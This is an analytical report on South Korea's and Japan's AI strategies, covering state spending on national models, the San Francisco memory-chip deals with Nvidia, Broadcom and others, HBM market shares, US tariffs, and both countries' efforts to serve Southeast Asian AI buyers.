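OpenAI has published a proposal that South Korea step back from sovereign AI and take a prominent place in OpenAI's own expansion. Both OpenAI and Nvidia have a commercial interest in what South Korea decides. Nvidia's chief executive has endorsed sovereign AI, and the company's sales rise when countries pursue it.

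Other critics accept the goal but worry about demand. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the state should be the first customer of Korean AI companies and buy their services instead of developing public chatbots itself, since start-ups need a record of sales to win other clients. The budget partly does this through a programme called "AI for Everyone", which will pay 250 billion won in 2027 for chatbots and agents based on Korean models and run by consortia under Kakao, SK Telecom and KT. The ministry expects to rent about 2,000 B200 processors for the programme and serve up to 10 million people a day. If even a quarter of that many people use the services regularly, that will be better evidence of the models' value than another round of jury scores.

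### Does the contrast with Japan hold?

Japan also funds a domestic foundation model through the programme it has assigned to a public laboratory and the company Noetra. The two countries' main model programmes compare as follows.

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| State money in one year | 4.7 trillion won (2027) | 387.3 billion yen, about 3.5 trillion won (fiscal 2026) |
| Share of GDP | About 0.16% | About 0.06% |
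| Share of related state spending | 50% of the science ministry's AI budget, 28% of all ministries' | About 31% of the special account's support for AI and chips |
| Processors planned | 10,000 Vera Rubin | 27,500 Rubin |
| Developers | Three teams, soon two, and a frontier developer | One main developer and 16 smaller projects |
| Main purpose | A general model close to the best Chinese ones | A model for robots and industry |

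South Korea spends about a third more on AI than Japan, and about two and a half times as much relative to the size of its economy. In this sense, Handelsblatt was right about the emphasis. South Korea's government also cares more about general-purpose models and has made choosing them a public event, whereas Japan's programme is mostly meant to improve robots.

The shares of state spending are weaker evidence of a contrast. South Korea looks far more focused on models than Japan if only its science ministry's budget is counted, but the difference disappears when the whole government's AI budget is used. Neither comparison is quite fair, because Japan's figure includes large subsidies for chip factories, while Korean chipmakers pay for most of their own. Japan also plans to use almost three times as many processors for its main model as South Korea, assuming both countries count them the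 same way, so judging by computing power alone, Japan might seem more committed to its own model.

In July, South Korea had four companies competing for support, while Japan had put most of its funding for AI models behind one developer. The frontier project brings South Korea much closer to Japan's approach, with one large pool of public and private money and possibly a single company to spend it. The ministry also wants the older competition to focus on models for particular industries, which Japan calls vertical AI.

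Japanese companies are moving the other way. Kim reports that the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, which used to combine foreign models or adapt them to Japan, is now developing its own foundation model, Sawara. It plans to install the model on customers' computers to keep their data in-house, and on 30 November it announced a subsidiary for defence and intelligence work. The same concerns about security and control drive the Korean programme.

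The contrast is most misleading alongside a total of 7,300 trillion won, because most of that total is private investment, while South Korea's emphasis on models appears only in its government's budget. On a like-for-like basis, chips make up about 62% of the investment that Seoul itemised in June, with the rest going to data centres, but only about 17% of Japan's plan. The 800 trillion won for four memory factories alone is 170 times the state's stake in the frontier model. South Korea's investment is more concentrated than Japan's, as Handelsblatt suggested, but it is concentrated in memory chips.

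## Whether the San Francisco deals make the two countries essential to the United States

In San Francisco, too, President Lee Jae-myung was offering memory chips. On 24 July 2026 he hosted more than 230 people there, including the chief executives of Nvidia, Broadcom, OpenAI and Anthropic and the heads of Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. Nguyen's (2026) account on the presidential office's website, *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*, also mentions researchers, investors and students but no American officials. American companies made promises that day, but the US government seems to have made none.

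Lee (2026) said in his *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* that South Korea would become an "irreplaceable pillar of the global AI supply chain". He presented the country as a trusted base for making AI chips, with enough factories to keep production going "through any crisis".

The offer makes South Korea a more attractive supplier, but it gives away some bargaining power. A country can use its exports as political leverage only if its customers believe it might withhold them, and Lee promised that South Korea wouldn't. The United States could find South Korea very hard to replace and still give it little in return.

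### What the $950 billion contains

Kim Yong-beom, Lee's chief of staff for policy, told reporters that SK Group would supply $750 billion of high-performance chips to technology companies including Nvidia, according to Yonhap's *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026). The rest of the $950 billion total is a $200 billion partnership between Samsung and Broadcom, an American designer of custom AI processors. The science ministry counted six agreements in all, which *샌프란시스코서 글로벌 AI 투자 이니셔티브…9500억 달러 반도체 협력* (서, 2026) lists.

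| Agreement | Announced value | Who pays whom | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix and SK Telecom with Nvidia | More than $500 billion | Nvidia pays for memory; SK Telecom pays for Nvidia's processors | Letters of intent |
| SK Hynix with Microsoft | None given | Microsoft pays for memory | Long-term supply cooperation, terms unpublished |
| Samsung with Broadcom | More than $200 billion, 2026–2030 | Broadcom pays for memory and chip production | Memorandum of understanding |
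| SK Telecom with Anthropic | None given | Joint investment in a data centre, split unpublished | Cooperation agreement, terms unpublished |
| Naver with Nvidia and Brookfield | $10 billion | Nvidia and Brookfield fund Naver's data centre; Naver buys Nvidia's processors | Investment and infrastructure supply agreements |
| Samsung SDS with Anthropic | None given | Samsung companies pay for Anthropic's models | Strategic partnership |

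SK's $750 billion and Samsung's $200 billion make up the whole $950 billion total, so it excludes Naver's $10 billion. The Nvidia partnership accounts for $500 billion of SK's share, which leaves $250 billion without a published breakdown. Microsoft probably accounts for much of that $250 billion, since MLex's *South Korea unveils nearly $1tr in AI initiatives at San Francisco event* (2026) describes the initiatives as mostly memory purchases by Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft.

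SK and Nvidia signed letters of intent, according to their joint press release (NVIDIA, 2026). Companies use such letters to record a plan before they negotiate a binding contract. SK Hynix warned that nobody should rely on the release for any contract or investment decision. The firmest part of the relationship was an earlier two-year memory supply contract. The two companies agreed to it on 8 June, according to *엔비디아-SK, 2년 LTA 공식화…이젠 삼성전자 차례* (박, 2026).

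Money in the Nvidia partnership would also go both ways. Nvidia would buy memory from SK Hynix, while SK Telecom would build a data centre of up to 2 gigawatts with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems and open the first part in 2027. Kim Yong-beom described all $750 billion as chip supplies, but the science ministry lists the data centre as part of the partnership's $500 billion. South Korea's June plan priced data centres at about $42 billion per gigawatt, so 2 gigawatts would cost around $84 billion. That means up to a sixth of the partnership could be Korean spending, much of it on American processors.

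Nam (2026), in *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms*, reported that the Samsung deal is a memorandum of understanding. Samsung would supply HBM and make Broadcom's chips in its foundry until 2030. Fortune (2026) wrote that Samsung had won a contract, while 조 (2026), in *삼성전자, 美브로드컴과 '5년간 2천억불 규모' 메모리·파운드리 협력*, wrote that the companies had entered talks about one. The second description is more accurate, since the announcement in StorageNewsletter's *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom Expand Strategic Collaboration Across Memory and Foundry Technologies* gives $200 billion as the companies' own estimate of what the collaboration could be worth.

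For Samsung, the foundry work may matter more than the memory. It already sells all the memory it can make, but its foundry is far behind TSMC and needs large customers. Its 2025 contract with Tesla was worth $16.5 billion, according to *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push* (Yang, 2026). If even a quarter of the Broadcom estimate became foundry orders, they would be worth about three times as much as the Tesla contract.

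### Data centres and money going the other way

Korean and American companies also agreed to pursue joint investment in 5 gigawatts of data centres with 2 million processors. SK had already announced 5 gigawatts in June, so the summit deals appear to add partners to an existing plan. The $950 billion covers Nvidia's part, up to 2 gigawatts, but not the rest, which includes a gigawatt-scale project with Anthropic and a possible expansion of SK's work with Amazon's cloud business.

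Naver's project is smaller but further along. It will expand Naver's first Nvidia data centre at Sejong from 55 to 200 megawatts. According to the company's announcement (NAVER, 2026), Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, will provide up to $9 billion of the $10 billion and Nvidia will provide $1 billion. Naver will pay any remainder, so it will contribute nothing if Brookfield provides the full amount. Naver will then have to earn enough from renting out computing power to pay for the infrastructure that Brookfield finances.

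Nvidia said the Sejong site would have roughly 100,000 processors, which puts the cost of the whole project at about $100,000 per processor. At that rate, the 2 million processors planned for South Korea would cost around $200 billion, a large share of which would go to American companies. Broadcom may pay Samsung the same amount over five years. The science ministry also signed a memorandum with AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, which could make South Korea less dependent on Nvidia but not on the United States.

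SK Hynix's revenue passed 100 trillion won, or $75 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*. If the deals, worth $750 billion, run for five years, they average $150 billion a year, about half of SK Hynix's annual revenue at its current rate. They are so large because memory has become so expensive, and they wouldn't require SK Hynix to sell much more to American companies than it does now.

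### Why HBM is scarce

HBM is hard to make because a single bad layer can ruin a whole stack of eight to sixteen chips. If each layer has a 99% chance of coming out right, a 12-layer stack works 89% of the time and a 16-layer stack 85%. HBM also uses roughly three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory. A factory that switches to HBM therefore makes less memory overall, and ordinary memory becomes scarce too.

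Buyers can't switch suppliers quickly, because they have to test each new type of HBM for months with the processor it will sit beside. SK Hynix had trouble at this stage with HBM4, the newest generation. In June the research firm TrendForce reported problems with the chips' data signals, which delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). SK Hynix used some of the capacity this left idle for ordinary memory.

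SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to rounded figures from the research firm Counterpoint (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). The two Korean companies' combined 83% is below the roughly 90% that Chanlett-Avery and Lee give, but up from 79% a year earlier. Samsung has gained quickly on SK Hynix. The research firm Bernstein estimated from export statistics that Samsung's HBM revenue reached $8.7 billion in the third quarter, against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix.

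CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* treats SK Hynix's HBM as an example of "architectural power". Nvidia designs its processors around HBM, so replacing it would mean redesigning chips, software and data centres. This is a good argument that HBM is hard to replace, but it doesn't show that SK Hynix is irreplaceable. Three companies make HBM to a common industry standard, and Samsung's share jumped while SK Hynix was struggling with HBM4. South Korea kept its position because the best alternative to SK Hynix was Samsung, which is also Korean.

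Unless HBM sales grow very fast, most of SK's $750 billion has to be for ordinary server memory and other chips. HBM made up about 14% of SK Hynix's $55.3 billion in third-quarter DRAM revenue, if Bernstein's estimate and TrendForce's figures in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, are both right. At that rate, SK Hynix sells about $30 billion of HBM a year, far less than the $150 billion a year in the July deals.

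South Korea's lead in DRAM is smaller. Samsung and SK Hynix had 66.5% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, and Micron had 20.6%. The Chinese company CXMT had 9%, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures cited in 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*.

### What American buyers could do instead

Micron is the obvious alternative, but it also sells everything it makes. A memory company with land, power and permits can build and equip a factory in two or three years, but a new site takes longer. Micron broke ground on a factory in Boise, Idaho, in 2022 and has been aiming for its first output in 2027. Its planned site in New York State will not produce much before 2030. American customers could speed up the work by paying in advance, but they would still have to wait for machines and trained staff.

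They could also use less memory. Storing each of a model's parameters in four bits instead of eight halves the space the model needs and the data the processor needs for each step. Some chip designers keep data in memory on the processor itself, which is faster than HBM but holds only a tiny fraction as much. So far, though, AI companies have used the savings to run larger models for more people, and they keep ordering more memory.

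Chinese memory is the least likely choice for American AI companies, since Washington would probably object and CXMT is behind in HBM. CXMT can still weaken South Korea's position by selling ordinary memory to phone and computer makers. High prices are funding its expansion. Its third-quarter revenue was seven times that of a year earlier, and its gross margin was almost 90%.

Very little of this can change the market before 2028. UBS expects Samsung to ship 41% of HBM in 2027 and SK Hynix 39%, measured by storage capacity, so the two South Korean companies would still supply about 80%. By the early 2030s, American buyers could have several other options if prices stay high enough for Micron and others to keep adding capacity.

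### Who could hurt whom

If South Korea stopped exporting memory, American AI companies would be in serious trouble within months. Nvidia could not ship most of its processors without HBM, and Micron makes less than a fifth of the HBM these companies rely on. In that sense, Lee's claim that his country is irreplaceable is true for now.

But cutting off memory would hurt South Korea at least as badly, since it depends so heavily on chip exports. 고 (2026) reported in *젠슨 황 "SK하이닉스, 최대 파트너"···최태원 "엔비디아가 최대 고객* that SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, has called Nvidia SK Hynix's largest customer. Samsung and SK Hynix also rely on American chipmaking machines and need Washington's permission to bring them into their factories in China. South Korea depends on American troops for its defence, too. An American president would therefore not take a Korean threat to cut off memory very seriously.

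The companies can use their position more easily than the government can, because they can raise prices. SK Hynix's operating profit was 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the fourth quarter, partly because memory had become expensive, according to 이 (2026), in *[글로벌 이슈K] "엔비디아도 못 피한 원가 압박"···삼성·SK하이닉스, 가격 협상력 커졌다*. South Korea gets profits and tax revenue from this, but no say over American tariffs or export rules unless Seoul can persuade the companies' customers to lobby for it in Washington.

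### Japan's materials and machines

No Japanese company signed any of the six agreements. Japan's claim to be essential rests on the materials and machines used to make chips. By common industry estimates, Japanese companies make around 90% of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print patterns on silicon, and about half of the silicon wafers. Tokyo Electron supplies nearly all the machines that apply and develop photoresist for the most advanced chips. Ajinomoto makes almost all of an insulating film that goes under high-end processors.

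Samsung and SK Hynix need many of these products to make memory, so Japan supplies the companies that supply the United States. A shortage of photoresist could stop factories in South Korea, Taiwan and the United States at once. The products are also hard to copy. A small impurity can spoil a batch of chips worth far more than the material, so chipmakers are reluctant to change anything that works.

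Japan has tried once to use this position against South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export controls on photoresist and two other chipmaking materials. Korean factories kept running by using their stocks, buying from Japanese companies' plants abroad and helping Korean producers of hydrogen fluoride, a cleaning chemical, to expand. By the time Japan lifted the controls in 2023, it had permanently lost some of that business. The most advanced photoresists proved harder to replace, but the episode gave customers a reason to look for a second supplier.

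Japan benefited more from its position when it worked with Washington. The United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, but the policy would have failed without the Japanese and Dutch governments, because Chinese factories could have bought much of what they needed from suppliers in those countries. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its own export controls in July 2023. The American need for Japan's cooperation, which is unrelated to the 370 trillion yen plan, is the best evidence that Japan is essential to the United States.

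Japan also hosts part of the American alternative to Korean memory. Micron makes HBM chips in Hiroshima, in a former Elpida factory that Japan's government has subsidised. If American buyers want to depend less on South Korea, some of their money will go to Japan.

### SoftBank and the investment pledges

SoftBank is the most visible Japanese investor in American AI. In January 2025 it became a founding partner of Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI, and by the end of that year it held about 11% of OpenAI. These investments make SoftBank important to one American company, but mainly as a source of money. Japan can't take back a data centre in Texas once SoftBank has paid for it, and OpenAI has many other investors.

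SoftBank has more leverage through Arm, the British chip designer it controls. Nearly every smartphone processor uses Arm's instruction set, the basic commands that a chip understands, and so does the Vera processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Switching to another instruction set would take years of work on chips and software. But Arm's engineers and most of its technology are outside Japan, so the Japanese government has little direct control over them.

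Japan and South Korea have also promised to invest in the United States. Both made their pledges in July 2025 to lower the tariffs President Donald Trump was threatening.

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | $550 billion | $350 billion |
| Rough share of a year's GDP | 13% | 19% |
| Main forms | Loans, guarantees and some equity from state-backed lenders | $200 billion in cash and $150 billion for shipbuilding |
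| Pace | Projects to be chosen by January 2029 | At most $20 billion of the cash in a year |
| Tariff ceiling in return | 15% on most goods | 15% on most goods |

Under the Japanese agreement, Trump makes the final choice of projects. Japan then has 45 working days to provide the money, and the United States can raise tariffs if it refuses. After Japan has received an agreed amount, 90% of the remaining profit goes to the American side. Few investors with a strong bargaining position would accept such terms.

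In February 2026 the two governments named the first three projects, worth about $36 billion. Of this, $33 billion was for a gas power plant in Ohio that a SoftBank company would operate, largely to supply data centres. Seo later reported that Japan meant to extend the investments to AI and semiconductors. The first three projects covered only about 7% of the pledge, but they address a US power shortage that is holding up data centres.

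South Korea moved more slowly because it needed a new law. In January 2026, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on the country to 25% over the delay. South Korea has since created a Korea-U.S. Strategic Investment Corporation to handle the money. Because of the annual limit, the cash part will take at least ten years to pay out. This protects the won from a sudden outflow of dollars and gives Seoul something to withhold if relations get worse.

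The pledges suggest that the two countries did not have strong leverage, but they date from before the worst of the memory shortage. By July 2026, memory prices were several times higher and American companies were competing for supplies, so South Korea, at least, was probably in a much better position to resist new tariffs.

### Tariffs on the day of the summit

The United States introduced new tariffs on 24 July, the day Lee spoke in San Francisco. The US Supreme Court had struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs in February, and the 10% surcharge that replaced them expired after 150 days. The new duties cover 60 economies. Washington argued that these economies do too little to keep out goods made with forced labour, according to the Direction générale du Trésor's bulletin.

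The 12.5% rate for Japan and South Korea is a ceiling on the combined duty, so the United States adds only enough to its ordinary tariff to bring the total to 12.5%. A product with no ordinary duty therefore went from 10% under the surcharge to 12.5%, while a Japanese product with an ordinary duty of 5% would have gone from 15% to 12.5%. Cars, steel and some advanced chips are exempt because they already face separate tariffs.

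The increase was small. The United States imported $126 billion of goods from South Korea in 2025, and an extra 2.5% on all of them would come to about $3 billion, less than SK Hynix earns in a week at its current rate. The actual cost must be lower because of the exemptions.

The European Union and Taiwan got a tariff ceiling of 10%. Taiwan makes Nvidia's processors, but its better rate was not necessarily a reward for being essential, because the EU got the same rate without a comparable role in AI chips. South Korea's near-monopoly on HBM evidently didn't earn it better treatment than either. Seoul responded by seeking an assurance that its total rate would not exceed 15%, the level it had already secured with its investment pledge. A separate American investigation into excess industrial capacity could still lead to further tariffs on South Korea and Japan.

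### The deals by December

The best confirmation came from SK Hynix, which told investors on 28 October that it had completed long-term contracts with 14 large customers, including global cloud companies (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). Most of the contracts run for five years, and together they cover more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers have to put down deposits, which makes it expensive to back out.

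SK Hynix did not name the customers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $750 billion is now under contract. Nvidia and Microsoft are the obvious candidates. The volume fits the July announcement well, since $150 billion a year would also be about half of SK Hynix's sales.

The dollar total is less certain than the volume because contract prices move with the market within an agreed range. Counterpoint found that third-quarter DRAM revenue rose 369% from a year earlier, while the number of bits shipped rose only about 4%. If prices fell, customers could take every chip they had promised to buy and still pay far less than SK announced in July. The contracts also limit price increases, and TrendForce estimated that ceilings already applied to about half of all DRAM purchases.

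Samsung and Broadcom do not appear to have either announced a final contract or dropped their plans by early December. The clearest delay affects Nvidia, where changes to the production schedule for its Rubin processors made it harder to predict how much HBM4 the company would need and when. SK Telecom's first data centre with Nvidia is not due until 2027, so it is too early to judge that project.

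Investors were much less confident than the customers. South Korea's main share index fell by almost 40% between 22 June and 30 July, despite the summit, before regaining 18% in a day. The French Treasury blamed the fall on renewed conflict in the Middle East, high valuations, worries about Chinese memory makers and investors who had bought shares with borrowed money. On 27 July, shares in Japan's Tokyo Electron and the chip-testing company Advantest each fell by about 10%. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors questioned whether AI spending would pay off and how companies would finance it.

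Orders held up in the meantime. American cloud companies had bought extra server memory even after negotiating their long-term contracts, and on 1 December TrendForce still expected DRAM contract prices to rise by 15–20% in the fourth quarter. The fall in share prices is therefore not evidence that the deals are failing. The fall could become a problem later if AI companies that depend on investors' money can no longer afford their data centres. Deposits would then cover only part of the loss, and South Korea's new factories would open in a weaker market.

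### Partner or supplier

Sung-han Kim, a former South Korean national security adviser, makes the most confident case that the United States needs his country. Writing for CSIS, he compares the United States to the brain of the AI revolution and says South Korea provides much of its body. He argues that inventing the best model isn't enough to win the competition with China, because a country also has to put AI into factories, robots and weapons. He says American manufacturing has shrunk too much for the United States to do this alone. He wants a permanent dialogue on AI, energy and chips, led by the US National Security Council and the South Korean presidential office.

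He is right that the United States needs help with manufacturing, but memory chips are the only area where South Korea is clearly the country it needs. Japan also makes robots and batteries, Taiwan makes better processors, and many allies could host data centres. He has to ask for a permanent dialogue, which suggests that Washington does not yet treat South Korea as the partner he describes.

Chanlett-Avery and Lee also call South Korea indispensable to AI, but they are more cautious about the political consequences. They describe President Lee's many foreign visits in 2026, including one to China, as an attempt to rely less on an unpredictable Washington. They ask whether the business partnerships can sustain cooperation between the governments while Trump's foreign policy could weaken it. The July tariffs suggest that business ties can strengthen on the same day that government relations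 worsen.

CSIS's paper on South Korea's exports comes closest to explaining why. A country can have excellent factories and still be "ultimately substitutable", because the companies that set standards and control software decide how everyone else's products fit together. Samsung makes phones, screens and chips but relies on Google's Android and Arm's instruction set. The paper cites Japan as a warning. Japanese companies built factories across Southeast Asia for decades, but Chinese competitors could replace many of them because Japan didn't control the wider system.

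Some of the July deals deepen this kind of dependence. SK Telecom will build its data centre to Nvidia's design, and Naver now plans to base its HyperCLOVA X models on Nvidia's open models. Both companies get better technology sooner than they could develop it themselves. But they would then find it hard to leave Nvidia, whereas Samsung and Micron also make the component that Nvidia buys from SK Hynix.

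There is still a good case for getting closer to the United States. A country that Washington trusts may get early access to processors and models, and a chance to influence the rules before they take effect. A long contract gives a memory company the confidence to build factories that a rival would need years to match. CSIS proposes an explicit exchange in which South Korea would help rebuild American industry and the United States would guarantee it lasting access to the best AI, so that allies would no longer have to fear another sudden order like the one in June. South Korea has already offered the factories, the memory and $350 billion. The San Francisco agreements gave it priority for Nvidia's processors, but the US government has not guaranteed it access to the best AI.

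## Whether they can offer Asia an alternative to US and Chinese AI

If South Korea can't get guaranteed access to American AI despite being a US ally and making memory chips, Thailand and Vietnam are unlikely to get it either. That gives South Korea and Japan a chance to offer the rest of Asia an alternative, and both are trying to do so.

Japan is more open about its aim than South Korea. On 25 July, the day after the San Francisco summit, South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026) described government talks meant to reduce reliance on the top American and Chinese firms and to promote Japanese companies abroad. In South Korea the ambition comes mostly from companies. Kim Byung-joon, a director at Naver Cloud, told ZDNet Korea in November that Asia had no clear leader in "AI factories", data centres that rent out large numbers of AI processors,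 and that Naver wanted to become that leader. Handelsblatt was therefore right that the aim exists, but it is much less clear what the two countries can deliver.

### What a buyer in Thailand can get

Suppose Thailand's health ministry wants an assistant that answers patients in Thai and summarises their records. It needs a model with good Thai, processors to run it on, an affordable price and engineers to fix it when it breaks. It would also want assurance that neither the US nor the Chinese government could shut the service down.

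Thailand is a favourable test for South Korea because Naver has completed a paid project there. Naver and a Thai company, Siam AI, agreed in May 2025 to build a Thai language model and a tourism assistant, according to NAVER's *From Thai LLM to Tourism-Specific AI* (2025). Naver finished the work at the end of that year and released the model as open source, according to Money Today's *Naver's 'AI Export' Bears First Fruit in Thailand, Creating Thai LLM* (2026). A Thai hospital, for example, can run it without Naver's permission. However, Siam AI's computing cluster uses American hardware, Nvidia H100 processors, according to Kaohoon International's *SIAM.AI CLOUD Launches Thailand's AI Infrastructure to Drive National Digital Transformation*, and Naver planned from the start to look for Southeast Asian partners with Nvidia.

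American and Chinese suppliers are already established in Thailand. Amazon opened a group of data centres in Bangkok in 2025, Huawei and Alibaba run their own there, and Thai developers have built several models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. Japan's best asset may be LINE, a messaging service that SoftBank and Naver have controlled jointly since 2021. It has 54 million monthly users in Thailand, according to Money Today's *Thai 'LLM' Development Completed…Naver AI Exports to Expand* (2026).

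| What the ministry needs | United States | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that knows Thai | Strong closed models | Strong open-weight models, which Thai developers adapt | Naver's open model with Siam AI | Joint models planned with Southeast Asian states, starting with Khmer |
| Processors | Data centres in Bangkok | Data centres in Thailand | Rental from Sejong from 2027 | Cooperation on data centres, mostly at the planning stage |
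| Price | Fees for each use | Free weights, low fees | Free weights, negotiated rental | Public money for some projects |
| Support | Large cloud businesses | Large cloud businesses | Naver, with few Thai projects so far | Japanese companies already in Thailand |
| Safety from a cut-off | Washington can close access | Nobody can recall downloaded weights | The same, but new processors need US approval | The same as South Korea |

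On these terms, the ministry would probably start with a Chinese model adapted to Thai, or pay an American company if quality mattered most. It would choose the Korean model mainly if it distrusted China, but such distrust is a weaker motive in Bangkok than in Seoul. The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* found that people in Southeast Asia have fewer qualms about Chinese AI, and that some consider American AI just as bad.

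If Washington cut off the supply of processors, a Korean model on the ministry's own machines would keep running, as a Chinese one would. But the ministry would have trouble replacing worn-out processors or adding more. A service rented from South Korea would have the same weakness, and the ministry would also depend on the Korean operator.

A smuggling case shows how Thailand could lose its supply of chips. In May, Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reported suspicions that a key company in Thailand's national AI effort had helped smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified the company as OBON, which created Siam AI. American prosecutors described the scheme without naming OBON. Alibaba, which Bloomberg's sources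 called one of the end customers, denied any involvement. If Washington restricted sales to companies linked to OBON, Naver's Thai model would still exist, but Siam AI could struggle to train or run a successor.

### What South Korean companies have sold

Naver is South Korea's most visible exporter of AI, although the government eliminated it from the national model competition. In August, Money Today checked the status of Naver's foreign projects. The table adds two later deals, reported in Telecompaper's *Naver Cloud partners Vietnam's FPT on AI factories and GPUaaS in APAC* and Lee's *Naver clinches $1.5 bil. AI computing deal with US firm* (2026).

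| Project | Agreed or announced | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, with Telkom and Cisco | March 2023 | No current cooperation |
| Saudi Arabia, virtual copies of cities for planners | 2023 | Three cities finished; second contract signed in May 2026 |
| Philippines, with Converge ICT | May 2024 | No current cooperation |
| Arabic language model | February 2025 | No progress |
| Thailand, with Siam AI | May 2025 | Paid work completed |
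| Morocco, 40-megawatt data centre | Due in 2025 | No progress |
| Vietnam, AI factories with FPT | October 2026 | Memorandum only |
| Computing for an American company | November 2026 | Contract signed; supply starts in 2027 |

Only one of the three Southeast Asian projects that Naver had announced before 2026 led to paid work. Naver said this was because its priorities and its partners' had changed. The Saudi contracts have gone better, but a digital model of Mecca doesn't replace an American or Chinese language model. Two other Korean companies, the telecoms company KT and the start-up Upstage, worked with Thailand's Jasmine group on a Thai model before Naver did.

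Naver's largest deal in the table is with an American company that runs trained AI models for customers. The company will pay 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion) for 20 megawatts of computing, a tenth of what Naver wants to offer by 2028. If Naver sold all 200 megawatts at that price, it would take in $15 billion. The Sejong expansion will cost $10 billion, which would leave money for electricity and staff, so the business could pay off. Naver had presented Sejong as a way to meet demand for sovereign AI in the Asia-Pacific region and the Middle East, but its first customer for the new service is American.

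Kim Byung-joon expects most of the business to come from private companies that need from a few to several tens of megawatts. Few ministries in Southeast Asia need that much. For governments, he has in mind a hybrid system that keeps sensitive work in the customer's own data centre and runs the rest at a private AI factory. Naver would have to prove that it can run an AI factory, which can have tens of thousands of processors. The largest single cluster it has operated had about 4,000.

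Naver may have a better way into Thailand through LINE Works, a chat service for companies. More than 100 Taiwanese companies have adopted it since it launched there in October 2025, and Thailand is the next candidate. The operator of LINE Works has added AI products, including one that answers phone calls. A company that already uses LINE could adopt these products without choosing a national AI supplier.

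### What Japan has delivered

Prime Minister Takaichi proposed a joint AI initiative to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in October 2025. In January 2026, Japanese and ASEAN digital ministers adopted their first joint statement on AI, which covers language models, data centres, security and training. The Jiji Press article *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI initiative* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) calls Japan's approach "made-to-order", in contrast to the ready-made systems of the United States and China.

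The best example is an agreement with Cambodia to develop a model for Khmer. Fewer than 20 million people speak the language, so large AI companies have little commercial reason to work hard on it. Japan could help here at a modest cost. Fulcrum's *Japan-ASEAN's Vision for Co-Creating AI* describes the goal as a degree of autonomy, well short of self-sufficiency, and a Khmer model could provide roughly that. But the agreement is only a memorandum of understanding, and Cambodia would still need processors.

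Other Japanese projects are small. The consumer goods company Kao is developing a model in Thailand that predicts the spread of dengue fever. Sony's research company has tested Tamil and other languages for SEA-LION, Singapore's family of regional language models. Kokopelli, which serves small businesses, matches Japanese companies with Thai ones and translates their chats. These projects are sensible, but none would let the Thai health ministry do without American or Chinese models.

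Japan was expected to propose an "Asia bridge" on advanced technology at the ASEAN summit in November, according to VOV's *Nhật Bản đề xuất Sáng kiến "Cầu nối châu Á" với ASEAN* (2026). Japan and ASEAN launched an AI Safety and Security Partnership at their meeting in Manila on 17 November. EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026) describes it as a search for ways to deal with new AI vulnerabilities. The partnership could help governments use AI safely, whoever supplies it.

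*A Proactive Japan Deepens Pragmatic Cooperation with Southeast Asia* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, says Japan appeals to countries that don't want to choose between Washington and Beijing, but asks whether Japan can "match ambition with delivery". Thirteen months after Takaichi's proposal, Japan has mostly produced agreements to cooperate.

The small size of the market may explain part of the delay. Jiji cites an estimate that Southeast Asia's AI market will reach $17.2 billion in 2033, nearly four times its 2024 level. SK Hynix currently takes in that much in about three weeks. Such forecasts vary widely, and this one may be far too low, but a Korean or Japanese company looking for profit will still serve American customers first. The roughly 10,000 Japanese companies in ASEAN countries are probably the best early market for Japanese AI, because they already buy from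 Japan.

### Chinese models and American conditions

Chinese developers have spread their models without waiting for government agreements. Their share of the world market for generative AI rose from around 1% to about 15% in the year to November 2025, according to Nikkei figures in TrendForce's *Chinese AI Models Reportedly Hit ~15% Global Share in Nov. 2025* (2026). By mid-2026, Chinese open-weight models handled most of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, according to Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*. The Chinese share of all AI use must be much lower, because OpenRouter's customers are unusually sensitive to price and its figures exclude direct use of ChatGPT. Neither the Nikkei nor the OpenRouter figures are specific to Asia, but The Wire China found corridors at Jakarta's airport full of advertisements for Huawei's and Alibaba's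 AI.

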